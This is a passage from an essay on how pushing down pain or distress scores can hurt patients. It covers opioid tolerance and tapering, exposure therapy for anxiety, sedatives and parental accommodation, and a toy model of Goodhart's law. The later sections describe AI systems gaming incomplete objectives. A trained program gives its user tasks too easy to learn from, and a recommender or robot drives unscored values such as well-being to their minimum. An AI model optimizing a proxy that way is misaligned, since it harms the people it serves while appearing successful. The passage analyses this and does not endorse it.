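Over-sedation happens within hours, but opioids can also do harm over months because the body adjusts to them. Opioids reduce pain signals by attaching to receptors on nerve cells in the brain and spinal cord. With repeated doses, the receptors respond less strongly, and other processes inside the cells speed up to offset the drug. The same dose then relieves less pain, which is called tolerance.

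The body's adjustments to an expected dose, a form of allostasis, also produce physical dependence. If the person suddenly stops taking the drug, the adjustments remain for a while with nothing to offset, and the person sweats, aches, feels anxious and can't sleep. Dependence is different from addiction, in which someone keeps using a drug compulsively despite the harm it does. Nearly everyone who takes opioids every day for long enough becomes dependent, but most do not become addicted.

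In opioid-induced hyperalgesia, the drug itself makes the nervous system more sensitive to pain. A larger dose helps a patient who has become tolerant, at least for a time, but it may make hyperalgesia worse. A doctor who sees only that a patient's pain score has risen from 5 to 7 can't tell whether the cause is tolerance, hyperalgesia or a worsening injury, and under a rule that ties the dose to the score, the dose would be raised in all three cases.

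The evidence for tolerance is much stronger than the evidence that hyperalgesia matters in ordinary treatment. Larry Chu and colleagues reported in 2006 that six patients with chronic back pain became both tolerant and more sensitive to painfully cold water after a month on morphine. In 2012 the same group published a placebo-controlled trial of about a hundred patients and found tolerance but no hyperalgesia. Experiments on animals, and on people who receive high doses over a few hours, show hyperalgesia more clearly.

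Suppose a woman's back pain is usually a 6, and her first tablet brings it down to 3. A year later, her pain reaches 8 as each tablet wears off, and the next one brings it down to 6. Her chart still shows each tablet lowering her score within the hour, but her pain at its lowest is now as bad as it usually was before treatment. These figures are invented, and many patients do better. To find out whether the treatment is helping her, a doctor would have to compare her pain over the whole day with her pain a year ago, or with the pain of similar patients on other drugs.

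### A year on opioids or on other drugs

Krebs, Gravely and colleagues made the second comparison in *Effect of Opioid vs Nonopioid Medications on Pain-Related Function* (2018). In their trial, known as SPACE, they randomly assigned 240 patients at veterans' clinics around Minneapolis to a year of treatment with opioids or with other drugs. The patients had had back pain, or pain from arthritis of the hip or knee, nearly every day for at least six months, and ordinary painkillers had not relieved it enough.

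A pharmacist saw each patient monthly at first and adjusted the drugs to reach agreed goals. Patients in the opioid group began with morphine, oxycodone or hydrocodone, up to a daily limit equivalent to 100 milligrams of morphine. The others began with acetaminophen (paracetamol) or anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen, and could move on to other medicines if those failed. The main outcome was function, meaning how much pain interfered with things like walking, work and sleep. The researchers expected opioids to improve both function and pain more than the other drugs.

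| After 12 months | Opioids | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Interference of pain with daily life (0 to 10, lower is better) | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Pain intensity (0 to 10, lower is better) | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Number of drug side effects (0 to 19) | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Function was equally good in both groups. Pain was half a point worse in the opioid group, less than the one point the researchers considered important to a patient. According to a summary from the American Academy of Family Physicians, 19 per cent of the opioid group dropped out of treatment because of side effects, compared with 8 per cent of the other group. Nobody in either group died.

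The patients knew which drugs they were taking, which could have biased their answers. But more patients in the non-opioid group had wanted opioids (37 per cent, against 21 per cent in the opioid group), so any bias from disappointment should have made the non-opioid drugs look worse. Close attention from a pharmacist may have helped both groups more than ordinary care would have. About one in nine patients in the non-opioid group also received tramadol, a weak opioid that the trial allowed as a last step.

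Here the pain score was a good guide, and over a year it showed no advantage for opioids. A hospital that collects ratings an hour after each dose would probably have reached the opposite conclusion, because opioids relieve pain well for a few hours. The trial does not justify withholding opioids after an operation or from someone dying of cancer. It also does not show what to do for people who have already taken opioids for years, because Krebs and colleagues did not enroll them.

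### What else drove up prescribing

Pain scores were only one of several causes of the rise in opioid use, and perhaps a minor one. The increase began well before the 2001 standards. According to the Bulletin of the American College of Surgeons, American pharmacies filled 76 million opioid prescriptions in 1991 and 97 million in 1997. By 2013 they filled about 207 million. The number grew by an average of roughly 3.5 million a year from 1991 to 1997 and 7 million a year from 1997 to 2013.

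Baker (2019, *Dismantling the opioid crisis*) attributes the faster growth to OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone that regulators approved in 1995 and that its maker, Purdue Pharma, marketed aggressively to doctors. Baker was defending his own employer, but the dates support his account. They are weaker evidence that the wider campaign for treating pain was not to blame, because it also gathered strength in the late 1990s.

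Opioid makers stood to gain a great deal when hospitals started looking for pain, and their marketing was also tied to the pain campaign. *At a Crossroads* describes how they played down the risk of addiction, claiming that people in severe or long-lasting pain did not face it. According to *U.S. Military veterans and the opioid overdose crisis*, drug companies used the fifth vital sign as a reason to prescribe and deliberately targeted veterans. In 2003 Congress's auditors reported that Purdue had helped pay for the Joint Commission's educational programs on pain.

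The extra opioid prescribing doesn't seem to have reduced Americans' pain overall. *Prescription Opioid Use and Satisfaction With Care* cites government figures showing that opioid use quadrupled from 1999 while the amount of pain people reported stayed the same. This comparison is suggestive at best, because an aging population might have reported more pain without the drugs.

### When prescriptions became the number to push down

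As overdose deaths rose, officials began counting prescriptions and doses and pressing doctors to lower them. In 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published a guideline advising doctors to avoid daily doses equivalent to 90 milligrams of morphine or more, or to justify them carefully. The advice was about starting and raising doses, but some insurers, pharmacies and states treated it as a fixed limit for everyone, including people who had taken higher doses for years. In 2019 three people who wrote the guideline objected publicly to this use.

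When someone's body has adjusted to a high opioid dose, a fast reduction, or taper, can cause withdrawal and a surge of pain. Some patients turn to illegal drugs. Others go back to their old dose after losing their tolerance, when a dose that was once safe for them can be fatal.

Alicia Agnoli and colleagues (2021) looked for these harms in the insurance records of 113,618 Americans who had taken stable, fairly high opioid doses for at least a year. They counted a patient as tapering if the average daily dose fell by at least 15 per cent. For every 100 patients followed for a year, there were 9.3 emergency or hospital visits for overdose or withdrawal after a taper, compared with 5.5 without one. There were 7.6 visits for a mental health crisis, such as severe depression or a suicide attempt, after a taper, compared with 3.3 without one. Faster dose reductions were associated with higher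 risks.

Doctors are more likely to cut the dose of a patient who is already in danger, since smelling alcohol on a patient or learning of an earlier overdose is a good reason to reduce the dose. A 2022 study by the same team partly addressed this problem by comparing 19,377 patients with themselves before and after a taper began. In the second year after it began, their rates of overdose or withdrawal and of mental health crisis were each about one and a half times what they had been before. This comparison rules out fixed differences between patients as the cause, but a decline in a patient's life could still have led to both the taper and the crisis.

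Marc Larochelle and colleagues (2022) excluded patients whose records showed signs of opioid misuse. Over 11 months, 1.10 per cent of patients whose doctors tapered their dose had an overdose or suicide event, compared with 0.96 per cent of those whose dose stayed the same. That is roughly one extra event for every 700 tapered patients. The risk from a careful taper is therefore probably real but much lower than the first study suggests.

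Some patients are better off on lower opioid doses. Joseph Frank and colleagues (2017) reviewed 67 studies of dose reduction, many of them in voluntary programs that also offered other help with pain. In the better studies, pain and function improved on average, although the reviewers rated the overall evidence as very weak. Patients who agree to a taper and can pause it when it goes badly have the kind of control that protected the animals in the shock experiments, unlike patients whose pharmacy suddenly refuses to fill a prescription.

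Opioid prescriptions were also a poor proxy for overdose deaths. American pharmacies dispensed over 40 per cent fewer opioid prescriptions in 2020 than in 2012, yet deaths from opioid overdose roughly tripled, mainly because dealers were selling illegally made fentanyl. The cuts may still have prevented some people from becoming addicted. In 2022 the CDC removed the specific dose limits from its main recommendations and warned against using the guideline as an inflexible rule.

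### Asking what the patient can do

Meanwhile, the American Medical Association dropped pain as the fifth vital sign in June 2016, and the American Academy of Family Physicians did so that September, according to Medical Economics. The Joint Commission also rewrote its standards. Its *Pain assessment and management standards for hospitals* (2017) calls it inadequate to monitor pain with numerical scales alone. Since January 2018, hospitals have had to assess side effects and what the patient can do, as well as how much pain the patient feels.

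The goals change as the patient recovers. Just after major abdominal surgery, the aim may be to take a breath without too much pain. A few days later, it may be to sit up in bed or walk to the bathroom. These goals are often a reason to relieve pain, because a patient who hurts too much to breathe deeply or cough is at risk of pneumonia. They are also a reason to stop raising the dose. A patient who rates his pain at 2 but is too drowsy to sit up needs attention sooner than one who rates hers at 5 but walks to the bathroom.

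For chronic pain, doctors can use a scale called PEG, which the SPACE trial used to choose its patients and adjust their drugs. Patients rate from 0 to 10 how bad their pain has been, how much it has interfered with their enjoyment of life, and how much it has interfered with their general activity. The last two ratings concern the patient's life more than the sensation, but all three rely on what the patient reports, so a clinic with a bonus for lower PEG scores could coax patients into giving lower ratings.

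Improving function can also be the wrong goal. A ward that earned money for every patient who was walking by the second day might hurry frail people out of bed. For someone in the last days of a painful cancer, who will not walk again whatever the treatment, lowering the pain score may be the best thing staff can do.

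## Anxiety treatment: short-term relief against exposure to what is feared

Unlike a dying patient, someone with an anxiety disorder usually has decades to live, so relief this evening is not worth having if it keeps the fear going for years. That relief is also easy to get. A woman who panics in supermarkets feels better within minutes of walking out.

Suppose her first attack came in a checkout line, where her heart pounded and she thought she was about to collapse. The next time she joins a line, her heart speeds up, she expects to collapse, and she goes home. The relief makes her more likely to leave next time, or to stay away altogether. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, meaning that a behavior becomes more common because it ends something unpleasant. Because she left, she never finds out that she would have stayed on her feet, so she is just as afraid the following week.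 *Exposure to exposure*, a protocol for training therapists, adds that an escape can feel like a near miss, which strengthens the belief that the danger was real.

Even if she stays in the shop, she can keep the fear going by taking precautions, which psychologists call safety behaviors. If she grips the cart, carries a pill in her pocket or brings her husband, she may believe that the precaution is why she didn't collapse.

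A helper who earned a bonus for keeping distress low would do the shopping for a woman who is afraid of shopping. Her distress scores would be low, but after a year she might be unable to make even a small purchase herself.

### How exposure therapy works

In exposure therapy, the patient repeatedly faces the feared thing in reasonable safety and stays instead of escaping. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* describes several forms, in which patients go to the real place, imagine it vividly, enter it in virtual reality, or deliberately bring on a bodily sensation that frightens them. The treatment works for phobias and other anxiety disorders, obsessive-compulsive disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

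The theory behind exposure therapy comes from animal experiments. A rat that regularly hears a tone before a shock comes to fear the tone. If the tone then sounds many times without a shock, the fear fades, which psychologists call extinction. Many therapists took this to be habituation, the process by which people stop noticing a ticking clock, so they kept patients in the feared situation until the fear had dropped.

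In *Maximizing Exposure Therapy*, Craske, Treanor and colleagues (2014) put more weight on inhibitory learning. In their account, the rat still remembers after extinction that the tone predicts a shock, but it has also learned that the tone can come without one, and the new memory inhibits the old. This explains why fear so often returns after a long gap, in a new place, or after an unrelated misfortune such as a car accident. A man who has overcome his fear of flying may become afraid again if he doesn't fly for several years.

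If that is right, patients learn most when what happens differs most from what they expected. Craske and colleagues draw here on a 1972 model by the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, which in simplified form is

change in expectation = learning rate × (what happened − what was expected)

Suppose the woman believes she has an 80 per cent chance of collapsing if she shops alone, and that her learning rate is 0.3 (both numbers are invented). After one trip without a collapse, her expectation changes by 0.3 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.24, so it falls to 56 per cent. After five such trips, it is about 13 per cent.

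Now suppose she brings her husband and believes his presence lowers the risk by 60 percentage points. She expects only a 20 per cent chance of collapse, so an uneventful trip hardly surprises her. The change is 0.3 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.06, which the model applies both to the supermarket, whose risk falls to 74 per cent, and to her husband, whose protective value rises to 66 points. The next trip surprises her even less. Each trip is pleasant enough, but however many she makes with him, she still expects at least a 70 per cent chance of collapse when she shops alone.

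Exposure plainly works, but why it works is less certain. The model simplifies real fear by treating the old expectation as shrinking, when exposure may only suppress it. *The Role of Expectancy Violation in Extinction Learning* (Gromer, Hildebrandt and Stegmann, 2023) described causal evidence for this inhibitory account as still elusive.

Craske and colleagues illustrate their approach with Roberto, a father of two with obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had unwanted images of suffocating his newborn son. The images horrified him, and he believed he would never act on them. He kept asking his wife to tell him he was a good father, and he had stopped tucking his children in at night. Her reassurance (which a chatbot could now supply at any hour) did not end the images or the avoidance.

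Roberto's therapist asked him to predict what would happen if he rested a hand on the sleeping baby's neck for ten minutes. Roberto was 80 per cent certain that he would try to suffocate the child. He did the exercise without his wife there, because he expected less harm when she was present, and he was to continue for the full ten minutes whether or not his fear fell. Afterwards they discussed what he had feared, what had happened and what surprised him. Craske's team saves calming arguments such as "the dog is unlikely to bite" for this later discussion, because a patient who hears them first will be less surprised by the outcome.

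### Where a session-by-session judge would stop

The chart shows an invented course of treatment for the woman who fears supermarkets. Scores are distress ratings from 0 to 10, and each square is one point of her weekly average.

| Week | Peak in the session | Average over the week | Plot of the average | Average if she stays at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no session | 4 | ■■■■ | 4 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | ■■■■■ | 4 |
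| 2 | 9 | 6 | ■■■■■■ | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | ■■■■■ | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | ■■■■■ | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | ■■■■ | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | ■■■ | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | ■■■ | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | ■■ | 4 |

*Illustrative figures, not data from patients.*

Her distress rises in each session because she is doing what she fears, without the escape that used to end the distress. It falls over the weeks because she expects disaster less. A program that stopped anything that raised her distress would end treatment during the first session. A program that compared weekly averages would end it after week 1. A program that added up all eight weeks would still favor staying at home, where her total would be 32 points, compared with 33 in treatment. If her weekly distress stays at 2 after treatment, her total becomes lower than it would have been at home in week 9, and the difference grows by two points every week after that.

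Many patients have an easier time between sessions than she does. Edna Foa and colleagues (2002) studied women who relived traumatic memories as part of treatment for PTSD. After they began reliving the memories, about one in ten had a reliable increase in PTSD symptoms and about one in five had a reliable increase in anxiety. These women benefited from treatment as much as the rest. Clinicians who stopped treatment whenever distress rose would therefore wrongly stop it for a minority of patients if they checked weekly, and for nearly everyone if they checked during sessions.

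### Alprazolam, exposure and what happened afterwards

Drugs can lower anxiety faster than exposure can. *Alprazolam and Exposure Alone and Combined in Panic Disorder with Agoraphobia* (Marks, Swinson and colleagues, 1993) reports a trial in London and Toronto that compared exposure with alprazolam, the drug that the monkey researchers used to reduce the stress of separation. Alprazolam is a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative that also includes diazepam (Valium). The 154 patients had panic attacks and agoraphobia, a fear of places where escape or help might be difficult, and had been ill for an average of eight years.

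The team randomly assigned each patient to eight weeks of either alprazolam or placebo, combined with either exposure or relaxation. Relaxation served as a psychological placebo. The dose of alprazolam was high, about 5 milligrams a day. Doctors tapered the pills to zero between weeks 8 and 16, and the team followed the patients until week 43.

Panic decreased considerably in all four groups, including the one that received two placebos. The treatments differed on other measures, such as phobias and disability. By the end of treatment, both alprazolam and exposure had helped, but exposure had twice the effect. The gains from alprazolam disappeared as patients came off the pills, while those from exposure lasted through the follow-up. During treatment, patients who had both did slightly better than those who had exposure alone, but afterwards they did worse.

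A clinic that judged itself by panic attacks would have rated the four treatments about equally. In a later analysis of the same patients, overall improvement depended more on less avoidance than on fewer panic attacks. Panic attacks can even become less frequent because a patient avoids more, as would happen if the woman in the supermarket never went out.

Withdrawal may explain some of the relapse, since panic can rebound when people stop taking benzodiazepines. But *Alprazolam and exposure for panic disorder with agoraphobia* (1994), another analysis of the trial, found that patients who credited their improvement to their pills were more likely to relapse. The link was stronger among patients who took the real drug, though it also held for those on placebo. A placebo can't cause drug withdrawal, so it seems to matter whether patients believe they coped by themselves.

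One trial is limited evidence that sedatives make exposure less effective. Watanabe, Churchill and Furukawa (2007), in *Combination of psychotherapy and benzodiazepines versus either therapy alone for panic disorder*, found only one other suitable trial that added a benzodiazepine to exposure. They pooled the two trials, which had 166 patients in total, and compared how likely patients were to respond to the combination and to exposure without the drug.

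| When | Relative chance of responding with the drug added | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| During treatment | 1.25 | 0.78 to 2.03 |
| Just after the drug stopped | 0.78 | 0.45 to 1.35 |
| 6 to 12 months later | 0.62 | 0.36 to 1.07 |

If 50 in 100 patients were still well a year after exposure alone, a ratio of 0.62 would mean 31 in 100 after the combination. The ratios are in the direction that inhibitory learning predicts, but each interval includes 1, so chance could explain all of them.

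The argument against alprazolam is also an argument against stopping it after a few weeks without replacing it. *Canadian clinical practice guidelines for the management of anxiety* give four benzodiazepines, including alprazolam, their top grade of evidence for efficacy in panic disorder. Antidepressants don't seem to cause the same problems later. In a review cited by Watanabe and colleagues, patients who received antidepressants with psychotherapy did better in the short term than those who received psychotherapy alone, and equally well in the long term.

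### Sedatives soon after a trauma

A benzodiazepine can calm a patient in under an hour if they are shaking after a car crash. Most people's distress after a trauma fades over the following weeks, probably in part because they keep encountering reminders of it and learn that nothing terrible happens. If a sedative interferes with that learning, distress that would have faded could become a lasting disorder.

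Early human studies suggested that taking benzodiazepines after trauma might increase the risk of PTSD, but the studies were very small. *Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder After Trauma* describes a comparison of 13 survivors who took benzodiazepines with 13 who didn't, matched for gender and severity of symptoms. After six months, those who took the drugs were three times as likely to have PTSD. In a small randomized trial by Thomas Mellman and colleagues (2002), 6 of 11 people who took a benzodiazepine sleeping pill for a week had PTSD at six weeks, compared with 3 of 11 on placebo. Chance could easily produce a gap that size. In rodents, diazepam given shortly after exposure to the smell of a predator led to stronger lasting fear.

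*The Challenges of PTSD Prevention* (2026), a commentary in a psychiatric journal, cites a meta-analysis of cohort studies in which people who received benzodiazepines after a trauma were 1.53 times as likely to develop PTSD as those who did not (confidence interval 1.05 to 2.23). At that ratio, if 20 in 100 people who did not receive the drugs developed PTSD, about 31 in 100 of those who did would develop it. But doctors tend to sedate the patients who look worst, who are more likely to develop PTSD anyway, so the drugs may be responsible for only part of the difference or for none of it.

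Clinical guidelines advise against benzodiazepines for preventing PTSD. *Benzodiazepines for PTSD*, a review of 18 studies with 5,236 participants, found the drugs ineffective for both prevention and treatment. A drug with risks and no lasting benefit is a poor choice even if it doesn't interfere with learning. These findings don't justify leaving an injured person in pain. In a 2010 study by Troy Holbrook and colleagues, injured American service members who received morphine early were less likely to develop PTSD.

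### Parents who keep the fear away

Parents can help an anxious child avoid what he fears. A mother might answer for a boy who is afraid to speak to strangers, or lie beside him every night until he falls asleep. Psychologists call this family accommodation, which means that relatives change their own behavior to prevent or relieve a child's anxiety. Each change brings immediate relief, which gives both parent and child a reason to repeat it.

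Aaron, Conran and Kiel (2026), in *Family Accommodation and Preschool Dysregulated Fear Interact to Predict Child Anxiety*, studied 138 children at ages 4 and 5. Children whose mothers accommodated more at age 4 were more anxious a year later, even after adjustment for their anxiety at 4. A mother one standard deviation above average in accommodation would report her child's anxiety as about 0.2 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The link was roughly two and a half times as strong among children who were very shy in mild situations, such as a chat with a stranger, as among those who were hardly shy.

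The same mothers rated both the accommodation and the anxiety, so a worried mother could have inflated both. A child's anxiety can also lead parents to accommodate, because a frightened child is hard to refuse. Novick, Meyer and colleagues (2023), in *Testing reciprocal associations between child anxiety and parenting across early interventions*, followed 151 very inhibited preschoolers through two programs for families. In one program, changes in the child's anxiety and changes in accommodation each predicted the other, and a second analysis mainly found that children influenced parents. Neither pattern appeared in the other program. They also cite a study of teenagers in therapy in which a teenager's anxiety at one session predicted the parents' accommodation at the next more strongly than accommodation predicted later anxiety.

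An experiment can get around this by changing what the parents do. The psychologist Eli Lebowitz developed Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions, or SPACE, which is unrelated to the opioid trial with the same acronym. The therapist meets only the parents. They learn to tell the child that they understand the fear and are confident the child can cope with it, and they gradually reduce their accommodation. They don't have to make the child do anything, so treatment can go ahead even when a child refuses to see a therapist.

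Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues' *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety* (2020) reports a randomized trial of 124 children aged 7 to 14 with anxiety disorders. The parents of 64 children received SPACE, and the other 60 children received cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), the standard talking treatment, which usually includes exposure. SPACE was no worse than CBT, within margins the team had set, according to parents, children and independent raters. Medical Xpress' *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior* (2020) reports that 87.5 per cent of the SPACE group and 75.5 per cent of the CBT group improved significantly, and that about 60 per cent of each group no longer had an anxiety diagnosis.

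The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how many children would have recovered without treatment, though probably far fewer would have. In a trial of 488 anxious children that John Walkup and colleagues published in 2008, 60 per cent improved a lot with CBT and 24 per cent with a placebo pill. It is less clear that SPACE works by reducing accommodation, because accommodation fell more with SPACE than with CBT but anxiety fell about equally. The children in CBT may have made up the difference by facing their fears with a therapist.

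Later studies are encouraging but leave that question open. Storch, Guzick and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized trial comparing standard versus light intensity parent training for anxious youth*, assigned 68 families to 12 video sessions of SPACE or to a book and four sessions. The response rates were 70 and 68 per cent. The short version may work about as well as the full one, or both groups may have improved partly with time, since this trial also lacked an untreated group. Two members of the team, including Lebowitz, earn money from SPACE books and training. *Tele-SPACE*, a study of group sessions for 50 mothers in a public clinic, found less anxiety and less accommodation afterwards, but it also had no comparison group. A Yale trial for teenagers, listed in Decentrialz's *Parent-Based Treatment for Adolescent Anxiety*, compares SPACE with general education and support for parents, which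 is a better test of whether cutting accommodation is what helps.

### How much distress treatment needs

Maximizing fear during exposure therapy would be no better a goal than minimizing it. Craske and colleagues cite several studies in which neither the drop in fear during exposure nor the level of fear at the end predicted how afraid people were at follow-up. In some experiments, people whose fear stayed high or fluctuated did better later, but the aim was to test their expectations, and the fear was a side effect. If a therapist pushes a man into an elevator and he runs out when his terror peaks, he has suffered a great deal and practiced escaping. Distress during exposure is worth tolerating for what the patient learns, and less distress is better if the patient learns the same thing.

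Safety behaviors may make exposure easier to tolerate, and the evidence that they do harm is mixed. *Optimising Exposure for Children and Adolescents with Anxiety, OCD and PTSD* describes a study in which children who sought more safety during exposure, for instance by checking for exits, improved less, but this may be only because the most anxious children checked more. Experiments with adults have also had mixed results. In one, people afraid of contamination used hygienic wipes after touching what they feared, and their fear returned no more than it did in people without wipes. Other experiments on fear of enclosed spaces did not find the expected harm. The supermarket example suggests a reason for the mixed results. When a husband's company lowers the expected risk by 60 points, the patient has almost nothing left to learn from the trip, but she can still learn nearly everything if she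 carries a bottle of water that lowers it by only 5. Craske and colleagues would drop safety behaviors at once if the patient is willing, and otherwise phase them out so that the patient doesn't quit.

A therapist can also respond to fear without trying to reduce it. In a study of people with spider phobias, some put their feelings into words while they faced a spider. A week later, they showed less bodily arousal and went closer to a spider than people who had tried to think differently about the spider or distract themselves.

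Exposure fails many people. *Maximizing expectancy violation and exposure outcomes in patients with PTSD* reports that about 30 per cent of patients still have clinical-level symptoms after exposure for PTSD. In the first SPACE trial, 22 per cent of families did not complete all the sessions and assessments. Some patients get worse and stay worse, and a therapist who explains every bad week as part of the process will miss them. Exposure is also suitable only when the fear is out of proportion to the danger. A woman who is afraid of a violent husband needs somewhere safe to live, and teaching her to stay in the room with him would be dangerous.

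*Exposure to exposure* argues that many therapists avoid exposure therapy because they have fears much like their patients', such as the belief that the patient won't be able to bear the distress. Skipping a hard session then relieves both the therapist and the patient.

Medication is a good way to lower distress for many patients, and it can work as well as talk therapy. In Walkup's trial, 55 per cent of the children improved a lot on sertraline, an antidepressant, and 81 per cent on sertraline with CBT. An August 2026 article in Contemporary Pediatrics reports that CBT, the antidepressant fluoxetine and the two combined all helped anxious children, with better results when CBT came before the drug. According to the article, starting with medication is reasonable when families can't find a therapist who offers exposure.

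## A simple model of when lower distress means lower welfare

Exposure therapy causes distress now to reduce it later, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much distress lies ahead and how much of it practice can prevent. A small model with invented numbers makes this trade-off exact. For now, it assumes that a person's welfare is only the absence of distress. This assumption favors the case for minimizing a distress score, so if minimizing the score still lowers welfare, the reason can't be that welfare includes other things.

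A person has a capacity for coping, C, which starts at 2. Every week for ten weeks, a helper sets a demand of size x, and the person's distress that week is x/C. A demand of 4 causes distress of 2 in someone with a capacity of 2, but only 1 in someone with a capacity of 4. Capacity then changes according to how hard the week was:

- It rises by 0.5 if x/C is above 0 and at most 1.5.
- It falls by 0.5 if x/C is higher than that, though never below 0.5.
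- It falls by 0.1 if x is 0, because the person gets out of practice.

After the ten weeks, the person faces n demands of size 8 that nobody can prevent, such as an illness or the loss of a job. Capacity stays fixed from then on.

A helper who shelters the person sets x at 0 every week, and capacity gradually falls from 2 to 1. Under matched challenge, the helper sets each demand equal to the person's current capacity, so distress is 1 a week and capacity rises to 7. Under overload, each demand is twice the person's capacity, and capacity falls to its floor of 0.5 after three weeks.

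| Policy | Distress over ten weeks | Final capacity | Distress per later demand | Total if n = 1 | Total if n = 2 | Total if n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter | 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 40 |
| Matched challenge | 10 | 7 | 1.14 | 11.1 | 12.3 | 15.7 |
| Overload | 20 | 0.5 | 16 | 36 | 52 | 100 |

A helper whose bonus depends on the ten-week distress score will choose shelter, which scores 0, the best possible. Shelter also produces the least distress over the whole period if only one hard demand follows, because ten weeks of practice cause more distress than they prevent. With two or more demands, matched challenge produces the least distress, and its advantage over shelter grows with each further demand. Overload produces the most distress however many demands follow, so the model doesn't support the view that any hardship is good training.

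### What tips the balance

Matched challenge beats shelter when the distress it saves later exceeds the 10 units it costs:

n × (8/1 − 8/7) > 10, or n > 1.46

The 1 and the 7 are the final capacities under the two policies. If the helper doesn't know how many demands are coming, the choice depends on the average number. An even chance of three demands or none averages 1.5, which narrowly favors challenge, with 11.7 units of expected distress against 12 for the other policy.

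How fast capacity grows matters as much as the number of demands. If practice added nothing and rest took nothing away, capacity would be 2 under both policies, the bracket would be zero, and no number of later demands could justify the ten weeks of distress. The surveys of lifetime adversity found small benefits at most, which suggests that many real hardships are closer to this case than to the one in the table.

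The size of the later demands matters too. If each were 2 instead of 8, challenge would be better only with six or more of them.

The last factor is how much weight the helper's objective gives to later distress. A ten-week bonus gives it none. A helper who counted later distress at a quarter of its real size would shelter the person unless at least six demands were coming. With two to five demands coming, this helper would choose wrongly despite sincerely caring about the future.

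Under the model's rules as stated, very easy tasks lead to less total distress than matched challenge. A demand one-hundredth the size of the person's capacity raises capacity just as fast, and the total is only 0.1 + 1.14n. A program trained inside the model would probably learn this quickly and give its user ten weeks of tasks too easy to learn from. Suppose instead that capacity grows each week by half of x/C, so that easier tasks build less capacity. The best steady level of x/C is then 0.4 for four later demands and 0.8 for nine. Some distress is still worthwhile, but a helper should look for the smallest amount that builds the capacity the person needs.

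### Four ways for a score to come apart from its goal

Goodhart's law covers several different mechanisms, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional kind comes from luck. A clinic that keeps the one therapist in twenty whose patients report the least distress has probably found one who is both good and lucky, so next year's scores will be somewhat worse. This is unavoidable with any imperfect measure, and by itself it produces disappointment more than harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does damage. The paper proves that the difference depends on how the gaps between measure and goal are distributed,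 with harm becoming more likely if very large gaps are common enough. Distress scores have at least one very large gap, since a patient in a coma reports no pain.

In the extremal kind, a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Among people with ordinary lives, those with lower distress scores are usually doing better. But a score of exactly zero for ten weeks is rare, and anyone who achieves it has probably used unusual means.

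The causal kind fits the shelter policy best. When everyone faces the same demand x, low distress indicates high capacity C, because distress is x/C. If a helper notices this and lowers distress by cutting x to zero, everyone scores 0 whatever their capacity, so low distress no longer indicates high capacity. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest causal case is a teacher who changes the grades, which improves the measure without teaching the students anything. Persuading the man with the toothache to call his pain a 3 works the same way.

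Adversarial failures need a second party with its own aims. In the standard story, which may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people started breeding them. A hospital manager who ties a bonus to pain ratings creates the same situation, even if every nurse on the ward means well.

### Scores that leave something out

The score in this model omits only the person's capacity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result about omissions. In their model, people value several attributes of the world and prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one means less of another. A robot keeps improving a score that covers only some of these attributes.

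Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its lowest possible level. This is because, as long as some missing attribute is above its minimum, the robot can give up a little of it to gain a little of something that counts, so the world hasn't settled yet. The second theorem gives conditions under which this leaves people arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough. The result then holds for every incomplete score and every route the robot might take.

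The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose the site starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total value of 16 (the starting amounts are invented). A program scored only on revenue and engagement first moves towards 5 of everything. The total rises to 20, so anyone who checked at this point would call the program a success. But its score can still rise, so it continues until the site has about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and none of the others, for a total of 14.1.

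Lowering distress may follow the same course. Early gains often sacrifice little. Draining an abscess, for example, takes nothing from the patient that he wants to keep. Trade-offs appear when these gains run out and efforts to lower the score continue. The theorems are therefore a much stronger argument against pushing an incomplete score to its limit than against lowering it at all. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the robot can do good if it leaves the attributes missing from its score untouched, or if people revise the score often enough.

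Adding final capacity to the helper's score is not enough, because the right weight for it depends on future demands, which the score doesn't include. Suppose the score adds w points for each unit of final capacity and subtracts one point for each unit of distress in the ten weeks. Shelter scores w and matched challenge scores 7w − 10, so challenge scores higher when w is more than 1.67. If w is 1, the helper chooses shelter even when five demands are coming. If w is 2, the helper chooses challenge even when no demands are coming, and the person's distress brings no benefit.

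*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this point, partly in answer to a criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only scores that leave something out. Suppose people would hate an outcome in which nobody can have more of one valued thing without having less of another. Then some score that includes everything they value, but with the wrong weights, will lead to that outcome. For example, a restaurant's software could track both meals served and customer satisfaction and still lead the restaurant to serve as many bad meals as possible. The proof shows only that such scores exist, and Cross and colleagues say they have not shown how likely anyone is to end up with one.

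### Is the horizon at fault, or the target?

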